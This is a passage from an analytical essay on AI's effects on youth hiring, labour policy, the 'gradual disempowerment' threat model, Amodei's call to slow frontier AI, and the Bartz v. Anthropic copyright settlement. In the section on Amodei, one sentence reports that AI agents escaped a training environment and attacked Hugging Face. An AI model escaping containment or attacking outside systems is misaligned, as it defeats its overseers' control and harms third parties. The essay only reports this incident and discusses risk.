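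The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in the Census Bureau's national survey was about 2 points, small enough to be chance, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll records over a similar period. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to the Bureau's recent changes to its population weights.

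### Fewer permanent contracts in France

The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris published a similar study in October 2026, using administrative records of hiring and departures since January 2019. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That gap of almost 21 points compares with about 4 points among workers over 50. Hires of young people on contracts of all kinds also fell in exposed jobs, by 22.1%, so employers did not simply switch to temporary contracts. Permanent hires of young software developers and computer engineers fell by 42%. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the shortfall in exposed occupations at 75,000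 permanent contracts a year.

These figures count new contracts, not people in work, so they can't be compared with the American 19%. Departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations. If a group of firms had 1,000 young permanent employees, of whom 300 left and were replaced each year, a 28% drop in hires and a 23% drop in departures would mean 216 people hired and 231 lost. Their young workforce would shrink by only 15, but there would be 84 fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

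The researchers also asked some 6,000 firms about their use of AI, and about 600 reported intensive use at the start of 2026. Since late 2022, these firms had hired young people less than the others had, but their total employment had not fallen significantly relative to the others, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). However, the researchers measured AI use only in 2026, long after the difference in hiring appeared, so it is unclear which came first. A firm that was cutting costs in 2023, for example, may have hired less and only later turned to AI.

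### Weak youth hiring everywhere in Canada

By contrast, Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), published in January, found that employment had generally grown since November 2022 whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. A second Statistics Canada study in October used the monthly labour force survey from 2006 to August 2026. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% between 2022 and 2026 in jobs with low exposure, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. If AI were the main cause of the decline, the hiring rate should have fallen more in the second group.

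Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. He also pointed to American tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth, and said it was hard to separate AI's effect from theirs. Figures from the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian research body, support his view. Mahboubi and Zhang (2026) report that openings for people with less than a year's experience fell in every group of occupations during 2025, with sharp drops in health care and education, where AI is unlikely to be the cause.

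The Bank of Canada used the same labour force survey and found something closer to the American result. Relative to 2019, unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while the rate at which people lose or leave jobs has stayed about equal. The two Canadian results don't flatly contradict each other, because the Bank looked at job-finding rates over a longer period, but they show that findings depend heavily on the measure and the starting date.

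### Missing office jobs

The largest number comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research body, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, some 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

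The comparison here is with a straight line projected from past data, so anything that has changed since 2019 contributes to the gap. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Their evidence on beginners is more specific but more modest. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the whole economy it hardly changed.

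### Why the findings differ

| Study | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | Jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations | Same age group in less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall |
| Banque de France and HEC Paris | New permanent contracts, ages 21 to 29 | Least exposed occupations | Down 28.3%, against 7.5% |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15 to 29, in jobs AI could more easily take over | Jobs with low exposure | Down from 3.2% to 3%, against 4% to 3.3% |
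| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | All white-collar jobs | Growth trend of 2005 to 2019 | 1.5 million short |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Hiring can collapse while employment barely changes, as in the French example. Young Americans in less exposed jobs did well after 2022 and young Canadians did not, so if the market for exposed jobs were equally weak in both countries, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs would be large in the United States and absent in Canada. Surveys also include too few people of a given age and occupation, such as 23-year-old accountants, to measure small changes, while payroll records include many but cover only one company's clients.

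The studies agree on more than their headlines suggest. None of the three that examine layoffs or departures found that AI had made them much more common, and none found a collapse in total employment. They differ on how much of the slump in hiring young people is due to AI.

Interest rates are the most common rival explanation, because American rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of the Stanford study was flawed in attributing the gap to AI. At their suggestion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested for the effect of interest rates. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and adjusting for sensitivity left the gap among young workers unchanged. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make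 goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. But the gap kept growing after rates had peaked, which would be unexpected if interest rates were the only cause.

Earlier over-hiring explains part of the decline. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic, then fell by about 30. By late 2022 it had fallen 13 points, back to its 2018 and 2019 level. The other 17 points came later, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

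The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI, because most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Journal du Net quotes the French researchers as saying that remote work also pushed firms to record their procedures in digital documents, which made the tasks easier to automate.

Weak demand for workers probably matters more than AI for young people as a whole. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that a shortage of openings raised unemployment among Americans aged 18 to 24 by 2.9 percentage points between April 2023 and late 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. Employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills added 1.1 points. That still makes AI a substantial secondary cause, and the estimate covers all young people, including the many who never apply for office work.

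On present evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some exposed occupations in the United States and France, especially programming. Nobody has shown how much of the decline in hiring AI caused.

### The case for labour policy

That uncertainty is an argument for leaving the matter to labour policy. Officials would need to know that AI is doing the damage to justify a safety measure such as withholding a model. An unemployment office can help without knowing the cause, because a trainee bookkeeper who can't find work needs income and a route into another job whether the cause is a language model, interest rates or a tariff.

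Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme that began in the 1960s, offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs to imports or to factories moving abroad. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Labor Department, and officials investigated whether trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Because help depended on the cause, two people dismissed in the same month from neighbouring factories could receive quite different help. The programme stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022, when its legal authority lapsed. Officials running a similar scheme for AI would find the cause harder to trace than with imports, because an employer who never advertises a post leaves no record of the reason.

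Someone also has to decide who bears the cost. In the bookkeeping town, each client saves €200 a month and 40 bookkeepers may lose their jobs. The clients, the firms, taxpayers or the AI developer could compensate the bookkeepers, or the town could leave them to manage on their own. Parliaments make this kind of choice when they set taxes and benefits. A developer's safety team has no mandate to make it, and if the team held back a useful model to save the 40 jobs, each client would keep paying the extra €200 a month without having been asked.

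The case for the safety framing is strongest on training. Every firm saves money by hiring experienced people and leaving others to train beginners, but if all firms do this, there will be too few experienced people in ten years. The shortage would then be slow to fix, because tacit knowledge takes years to acquire. A developer that sells automation to a whole profession could see this coming before any single employer, but it has no way to make accounting firms take on trainees. Governments can push firms to train people, and Britain has tried. Since 2017 it has charged large employers 0.5% of their pay bill, which they can recover by spending it on apprenticeships. Many spent it on training their existing staff, and fewer young people started apprenticeships.

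### Insurance, retraining and notice

Most existing policy tools were designed for people who lose a job, so they are poorly suited to helping people who aren't hired in the first place.

Unemployment insurance is the clearest example. It normally pays people who have worked and contributed for some time, so a graduate who has never had a job usually gets nothing. Denmark, however, lets new graduates join an unemployment fund and draw a reduced benefit. The benefit doesn't create jobs, but it gives young people time to look for a suitable one.

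Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a new one at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers aged 50 and over with modest earnings, which covered half of the loss for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme paid for itself through extra taxes and lower benefits. These results are encouraging for older clerical workers, but wage insurance can't help young people looking for a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

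Retraining has a less consistent record. In an earlier study of the same programme, Hyman used the fact that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, which made it partly a matter of luck who got help. Workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but by the end of the decade they no longer earned more per year. A randomised evaluation of the main federal job programmes found that help from a counsellor raised people's earnings, but that also offering them money for training brought no further gain within the 30 months of the study.

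Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Only about one in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate, so people who can already do the work may still have to spend time and money proving it. Governments could lower that barrier cheaply by requiring licences for fewer jobs.

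If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right about codified knowledge, more classroom teaching may also be the wrong remedy for young workers. Beginners lack practice, which they used to get by doing the routine work that AI now does. Paid placements would fit better, but they are scarce. The Burning Glass Institute found that demand for high-quality work-based learning in Colorado far exceeds supply.

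Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather create jobs than compensate people for losing them. Irwin and Brown describe his plan to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for work in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that a tight labour market gives workers options and lets them demand better pay. Unlike insurance, the plan would reach people who have never had a job. It would not give a trained accountant an accounting job, and nobody knows whether the revenue would be large enough.

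Governments also want better information about whether technology is causing layoffs. American law already requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, generally 60 days ahead, and New York State requires 90. In March 2025 New York began asking employers on its notice form whether automation or other technological innovation had contributed to the layoffs. In the first year, press reports found no employer that had answered yes, although Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among the firms filing notices.

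In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs due to AI to the Labor Department every quarter. The bill went to a Senate committee. Its most useful provision may be a less noticed requirement to report jobs that employers decided not to fill because of AI. This would cover the kind of loss the payroll and French studies found, whereas New York's form covers only dismissals.

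Counts of jobs lost to AI rely on employers' explanations. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which collects announcements of job cuts, found that American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts they announced in 2025. Some may have blamed AI rather than falling sales because investors prefer that explanation. Others have reason not to mention AI, particularly on a government form. The figure could therefore be too high or too low, and it leaves out people who were never hired. Payroll records are a better guide, though they can't show why employment changed.

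### Whether labour policy is fast enough

The main objection to relying on ordinary policy is that it is too slow. Retraining takes years, the bill on reporting layoffs has been delayed in Congress, and legislators let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse. Meanwhile, AI developers release stronger models every few months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues documented the gap among young workers almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and it grew from 15% to 19% in the following year. If AI agents replaced office workers in many occupations at once, ministries would still be collecting data when the layoffs came. On this view, only the developers can act in time, by releasing the most disruptive abilities slowly or by waiting until help is in place.

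Governments can expand income support quickly. In March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic shutdowns, the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to the self-employed and to people whose work record was too short to qualify. Some states took months to pay everyone, and fraudsters stole a great deal of money, which is a reason to repair the payment systems before the next shock. Part of the American system also expands without a new law, because benefits last longer once a state's unemployment rate passes a fixed level.

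If developers delayed new models, this would also gain little time, because employers can automate routine office work with models already on sale. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments will have some warning anyway, and developers could give them more by telling labour ministries early how customers use a new model. Anthropic already publishes some of this information about Claude.

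The reply is weaker for jobs and training. Governments can send out money within weeks, but nobody can create a hundred thousand traineeships that quickly. The reply also assumes that a shock would be visible. In the American system, a rise in unemployment triggers longer benefits. But French firms cut their hiring of young people without cutting their workforce much, and graduates who stay at university or take work in a café don't appear in the unemployment figures. A government that wanted an early trigger would do better to tie it to the number of people under 26 who start a first permanent job.

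## The argument that mass job loss would weaken human control

Some AI researchers think that mass unemployment would cost people much of their power over governments and companies, which now depend on human work. Unemployment insurance and retraining are meant to make up for lost income. If the researchers are right, a monthly payment from the state would not restore people's power, and it might leave them dependent on a government they could no longer control. This is the most serious reason to treat employment as a safety matter, because mass job loss could lead to what many safety researchers fear most, humanity losing control of its future.

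### Why states and firms need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It describes a slow loss of human influence that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, whereas many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover by machines that deceive their makers.

Kulveit and colleagues start from how people influence large institutions today. Some of that influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest comes from institutions needing them. Companies have to attract workers and please customers, and most customers have money because they work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to run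 schools and to avoid provoking a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

People have some power over employers and governments that depend on their work and taxes, and AI could weaken it. A strike has little force against an employer that can run without its staff. A government that draws most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If AI also did the work of soldiers, police officers and clerks, the government would no longer depend on people who can refuse an order. Automating a police force could therefore weaken human control more than automating every call centre in the country, although it would eliminate far fewer jobs.

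Human control could weaken without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that uses AI to decide faster, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes AI even harder to do without. Companies can then use their profits from automation to lobby against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture, where AI could produce and spread songs, stories and political ideas faster than societies learn to resist the harmful ones.

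Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say over the economy or the state. Under absolute disempowerment, people can't compete with AI for land and energy, and may be unable to afford necessities. They argue that this could end in human extinction or something comparable.

One of Anthropic's economic scenarios resembles an early stage of the milder outcome. According to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, the most extreme of the three has annual growth reaching 15% while labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. If a national income of 100 grew at that rate for four years, it would reach about 175. Workers' total income would rise from 60 to 79, and income from capital from 40 to 96. Workers as a group would be richer, but nearly one in five knowledge workers would have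 no job, and owners of capital would have far more money to spend on politics.

### Evidence from oil states

Evidence can test some parts of this argument better than others. Historians can study whether governments treat people worse when they don't need their work, and economists can measure how much work AI replaces. But nobody can yet observe how votes, law and property would hold up in an economy that runs without human labour.

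As a historical example, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes. Their governments can use this money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics.

The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001, using data on 113 countries, that oil states are less democratic on average. But oil may be common in places that were autocratic for other reasons. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over as much as two centuries and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

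If Ross and Andersen are right, the danger depends on who collects the profits from AI. Private companies, mostly American and Chinese, now earn them. A government that managed to tax those companies heavily could come to resemble an oil monarchy. Most governments have no such companies to tax, so they could lose workers' income tax without replacing it. They would be weak as well as unresponsive, which the comparison with oil states doesn't cover.

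Norway was a stable democracy before it began producing oil in 1971 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But most adult Norwegians work and pay income tax, so the government has continued to need them. Kuwait is closer to the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The state employs most working citizens, foreigners do most of the work in private firms, and nobody pays income tax. Kuwaitis live well, and for decades they had one of the most active parliaments in the Gulf, but the emir suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

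Even Kuwait needs human soldiers, officials and labourers, many of them foreigners with no vote. The record of oil states therefore only weakly supports the direction of the argument, and it can't show how far people's influence would fall.

### Votes, law and ownership

Pensioners are the best counterexample. They do little paid work and can't strike, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budget of nearly every rich democracy, partly because pensioners vote. So a group can evidently protect its income for a long time without paid work. However, pensioners have allies that a population entirely without work would lack. Younger workers expect to grow old themselves, and the government that pays pensions still depends on those workers' taxes.

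A constitution could also protect people by guaranteeing the vote and a minimum income, but judges, police officers and soldiers have to enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace them too. Legislators could require that humans keep these jobs, which would cost much less than protecting employment in general and address the fear of losing control more directly. Kulveit and colleagues' own proposals include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions.

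Ownership might replace wages more completely, since dividends would rise as pay fell if everyone held shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would preserve people's power. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its initial wealth. But the aristocrats' wealth was mostly in land, while the fastest growth was in industry. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would benefit from growth in any sector.

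It also matters whether people own the asset or only receive payments from it, because shares in a personal account would be harder to take away. Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend to about half of what the usual formula would have paid. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators had to approve the money each year, like other spending, so Alaskans had no individual claim they could enforce.

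This distinction partly answers the most original point in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about redistribution. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the economic problem by making people depend on the state. A government that once needed its citizens' taxes could then threaten their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from the economy to the state. This is a much stronger objection to a basic income that politicians can cut than to property that people own outright or to wage insurance, which helps people who are still working.

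### How much work AI would have to replace

The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, and forecasts of job loss differ widely. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjusted, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect from AI on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

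The fall in hiring of young people is therefore an early warning at most. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, labour receives 45% of national income in 2030 and most knowledge workers still have jobs, so a government would still need its people.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that waiting is dangerous, because people who have lost their influence can't use it to win it back. That is a fair reason to act before the proof is complete. But on its own it would justify acting on almost any frightening forecast, so it best supports measures that are cheap or useful anyway, such as their proposal to measure the problem. Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Governments could monitor how far courts and security forces rely on AI.

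### Whether people would resist

Some critics doubt that people would let any of this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as what drives history and people as passive. He observes that the feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse. Strikes, protests, new political parties and changes of public mood would counteract this, but the scenarios mostly leave them out. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

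Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They worry that even if people noticed, a country that restrained AI would fall behind one that didn't, and the companies profiting from automation would influence both public opinion and the law. They also admit that any limit becomes more tempting to evade as AI becomes more valuable.

Jedlička is probably right that the scenario underrates resistance. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders found common ground against AI companies in September 2026, when most people still had their jobs. But some of the most effective forms of resistance, such as strikes, depend on employers needing workers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, so people have a reason to bargain over automation now.

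Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a rupture in society before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity. On that view, fear of losing work could do political damage even if the economists who predict modest job losses are right. Labour ministries can reduce that fear by improving insurance and training, whatever happens to AI.

### A safety agenda for work

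The same worry about power appears in Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, which appeared in April 2025 and cites Kulveit and colleagues. The three researchers argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of human agency and economic dignity at work. They list six risks:

- Developers rush out models and leave society to pay later, through insecure jobs and unstable incomes. Hazra and colleagues call this technical debt, a software term for shortcuts that someone must eventually repair.
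- Automation outpaces workers' ability to adapt, and the gains go mainly to the highly skilled.
- A few companies and their owners take most of the benefit, while workers lose bargaining power.
- Poorer countries come to depend on AI that others build and control.
- Students and researchers who lean on AI learn less.
- Developers train models on protected works without fair payment, which lowers the value of creative work.

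Hazra and colleagues support their case with a study of online job markets, in which posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after the release of ChatGPT, and posts for image creation by 17% after AI image tools appeared. Clients in these markets hire by the task and can switch to AI quickly, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary employment.

Most of their proposals are for governments. They want broader unemployment insurance, retraining, and competition policy that weakens the largest AI companies. They also want laws requiring developers to watermark AI output, disclose their training data and pay copyright owners royalties based on how much their work contributed. They say workers should organise, as the Writers Guild of America has done, and lobby so that companies don't write the rules alone. They ask less of AI researchers, who should consider displacement when they build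 systems that automate work, make their models and data open, and improve the tests for watermarks.

They considered slowing AI down and saw some logic in it, but they expected development to move to other countries. So although the paper asks for safety to put work first, it mostly relies on the policy framing for its remedies. Kulveit and colleagues do too, proposing taxes on AI revenue, faster and more representative democratic processes, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. They regard limits on AI's influence mainly as stopgaps and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They also say that making each model follow its designers' intentions, the central tool of safety research, would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path from displaced labour to people who can't afford to live, and reaches a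 similar view. It concludes that much of the work of managing that risk would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs.

The safety framing still adds something, because labour ministries usually act on harm they can measure, and they count lost income but not lost influence. If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, governments should ask whether each jobs programme leaves people more or less able to resist the state and large companies. That test would favour helping people stay in work or own shares over paying them to stay at home.

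### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei made the most prominent recent attempt to put economic harm beside other AI dangers. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that the post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours. The public was already uneasy because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a training environment and attacked the technology company Hugging Face.

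Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He named three kinds of serious risk: losing control of AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and "serious economic disruption". But the two developments that he says changed his mind do not concern jobs. They were AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

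Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wants developers to use the time gained to improve alignment, interpretability, testing and their own operations.

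Amodei had covered workers separately. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. *Anthropic'in üst düzey yöneticisinden kritik yapay zeka çağrısı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, describes the labour measures he recommended at the time.

| Proposal | Essay | Effect on a displaced worker |
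|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside AI companies | September | None directly; early warning if they report on abilities relevant to work |
| Limits on pace, agreed by companies in democracies | September | Later displacement for those still in work |
| Agreement with authoritarian states | September | The same, if it holds |
| More work on alignment, interpretability, testing and operations | September | None directly |
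| Wage insurance | June | Replaces part of the pay lost in a worse job |
| Incentives for employers to avoid layoffs | June | May save the job |
| Training grants | June | May lead to another job |
| Basic income or capital accounts in the longer term | June | Income without a job |

Alongside the June essay, Anthropic published a proposed law on testing frontier models and a separate policy framework on job losses. It therefore separated safety from labour policy, much as the European drafters separated safety from copyright.

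A delay helps workers, but insurance could help them more. Take a translator aged 45 who earns $50,000 a year and would earn $35,000 in her next job. If AI replaces her now, she loses $15,000 a year for 20 years, or $300,000. If companies slow down and she keeps her job for two more years, she loses $270,000. Insurance that covered half of her loss until retirement would pay her $150,000 even without a delay. A delay also makes her clients wait for cheaper translation, while with insurance they get it immediately and part of the gain is used to pay her.

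Amodei argues that a slower pace would also give the public more time to deliberate. Legislators could help workers a great deal by using that time to repair unemployment insurance or create traineeships, but nothing in his September plan requires them to.

Some replies to Amodei concerned who would gain. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported outside auditors but also wanted companies to spread the benefits of AI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He meant giving countries and firms wide access to models, which doesn't guarantee workers an income. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few dominant companies bend competition rules and called the arrangement "a cartel by any other name". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but complains that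 he would leave the industry to regulate itself. Karpf points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose fines, whereas evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will either join it or be outmatched.

That complaint is even stronger for jobs. Companies that agreed on a pace would also decide how fast other people's work disappeared, and workers would have no say. The companies also have a large interest in the result. Truthdig reports that Anthropic, preparing to sell shares, estimated its potential market at about $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on the pay of the world's knowledge workers.

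The plan also needs cooperation from the United States and China, which were both unwilling in September. Donald Trump rejected new guardrails as a constraint that would benefit China, and Chinese officials called the proposal an American attempt to contain their country, according to an article that month in Social Europe. Any country can improve its unemployment insurance without their agreement.

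### What voters say about job losses

A survey that preceded this debate gives some evidence of public opinion on the two framings. SCOaPP-11, designed by four European and Korean research institutions, covered 24,493 people in 11 rich countries between 2024 and 2025. Social Europe reports that a majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents were split about evenly between national and supranational oversight.

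The survey also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, under three conditions. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the prospect of new jobs made every political group more lenient.

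The Social Europe article takes this as evidence that people care how the gains and losses from AI are shared. The effect of new jobs fits that reading, but the effect of profits doesn't fit it well, because fewer respondents wanted strict rules when owners gained and workers lost than when nobody gained. Many people seem willing to accept some job losses if someone benefits, and more willing if the benefits include new jobs. The survey didn't cover political power, so it can't show whether people value new jobs for the influence that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind or simply for the pay.

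Support for strict workplace rules tended to be lower in Denmark, Norway and South Korea. Social Europe suggests that generous unemployment insurance may make people more tolerant of automation, which fits the two Nordic countries better than South Korea, where benefits are less generous. If this is right, generous insurance would protect people's incomes but make them less inclined to contest automation during the years when employers still need them, a side effect that would trouble Kulveit and colleagues.

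## A copyright settlement over pirated books

Someone who loses a job to AI can rarely sue the company that built the model, because the law doesn't forbid making a tool that replaces people. Authors are better placed because copyright law gives them a claim over copies of their work. Three American writers brought such a claim in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright owners of nearly half a million books. The first payments went out in November 2026. The case is good evidence that existing law can make an AI developer pay, but the payment was for downloading pirated books, and the judge had already ruled that training the company's models on books was lawful.

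### How Anthropic got its books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, downloaded a collection of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and a year later Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate site. Many were duplicates, including five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. Anthropic could have bought the books, but Amodei wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

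By 2024 Anthropic had grown wary of training on pirated books but kept the copies it had. It hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain all the books in the world. He sent an email or two to large publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put the scans and the pirated files in a central library that it meant to keep for ever, including any books it didn't use for training.

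To train a model, engineers picked books from this library and copied each one several times. They made a working copy, stripped out page numbers and headers, and converted the text into tokens, the words and parts of words that a model handles as numbers. The writers argued that the finished model also contained a compressed copy of each book. Alsup assumed this for the sake of argument.

### What the judge allowed

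American law permits copying without the owner's consent if the use is fair. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original. Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 and judged each of Anthropic's uses of the books separately.

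Alsup found that training was fair use and highly transformative, because people buy books to read them, while Anthropic used them to build a tool that writes new text. He compared the model to a person who reads many good novels, remembers them and then writes something different, and said nobody expects her to pay each time she recalls a book. Anthropic had copied whole books, but he accepted this because training takes billions of words. The writers objected that Anthropic could have used other texts. Alsup thought this a stronger point, but the law required only that the copying be reasonably necessary.

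It also mattered that the writers did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books. Anthropic had placed filters between the model and the public. Alsup wrote that authors could bring a different case if infringing text ever got through.

Scanning the bought books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each copy, destroyed the paper and kept one digital file in its place, so the number of copies did not rise, and it did not share the files outside the company.

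Alsup ruled that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use. He treated building a permanent collection as a separate use that merely replaced copies Anthropic could have bought. Training models on some of the books did not excuse it, and neither did buying the same titles later. He doubted that any company could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it was on sale, even to train a model immediately and then delete the file. But *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sher Tremonte, points out that he did not have to decide that question because Anthropic had kept the files for other purposes.

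Some writers' groups disliked the ruling, but Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, praised Alsup's analysis as thoughtful in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025).

### What Anthropic agreed to pay

Alsup then allowed the three writers to sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in the books from the two large pirate libraries, if the books met certain conditions. The court had set a trial on damages for December 2025, but the two sides settled in August.

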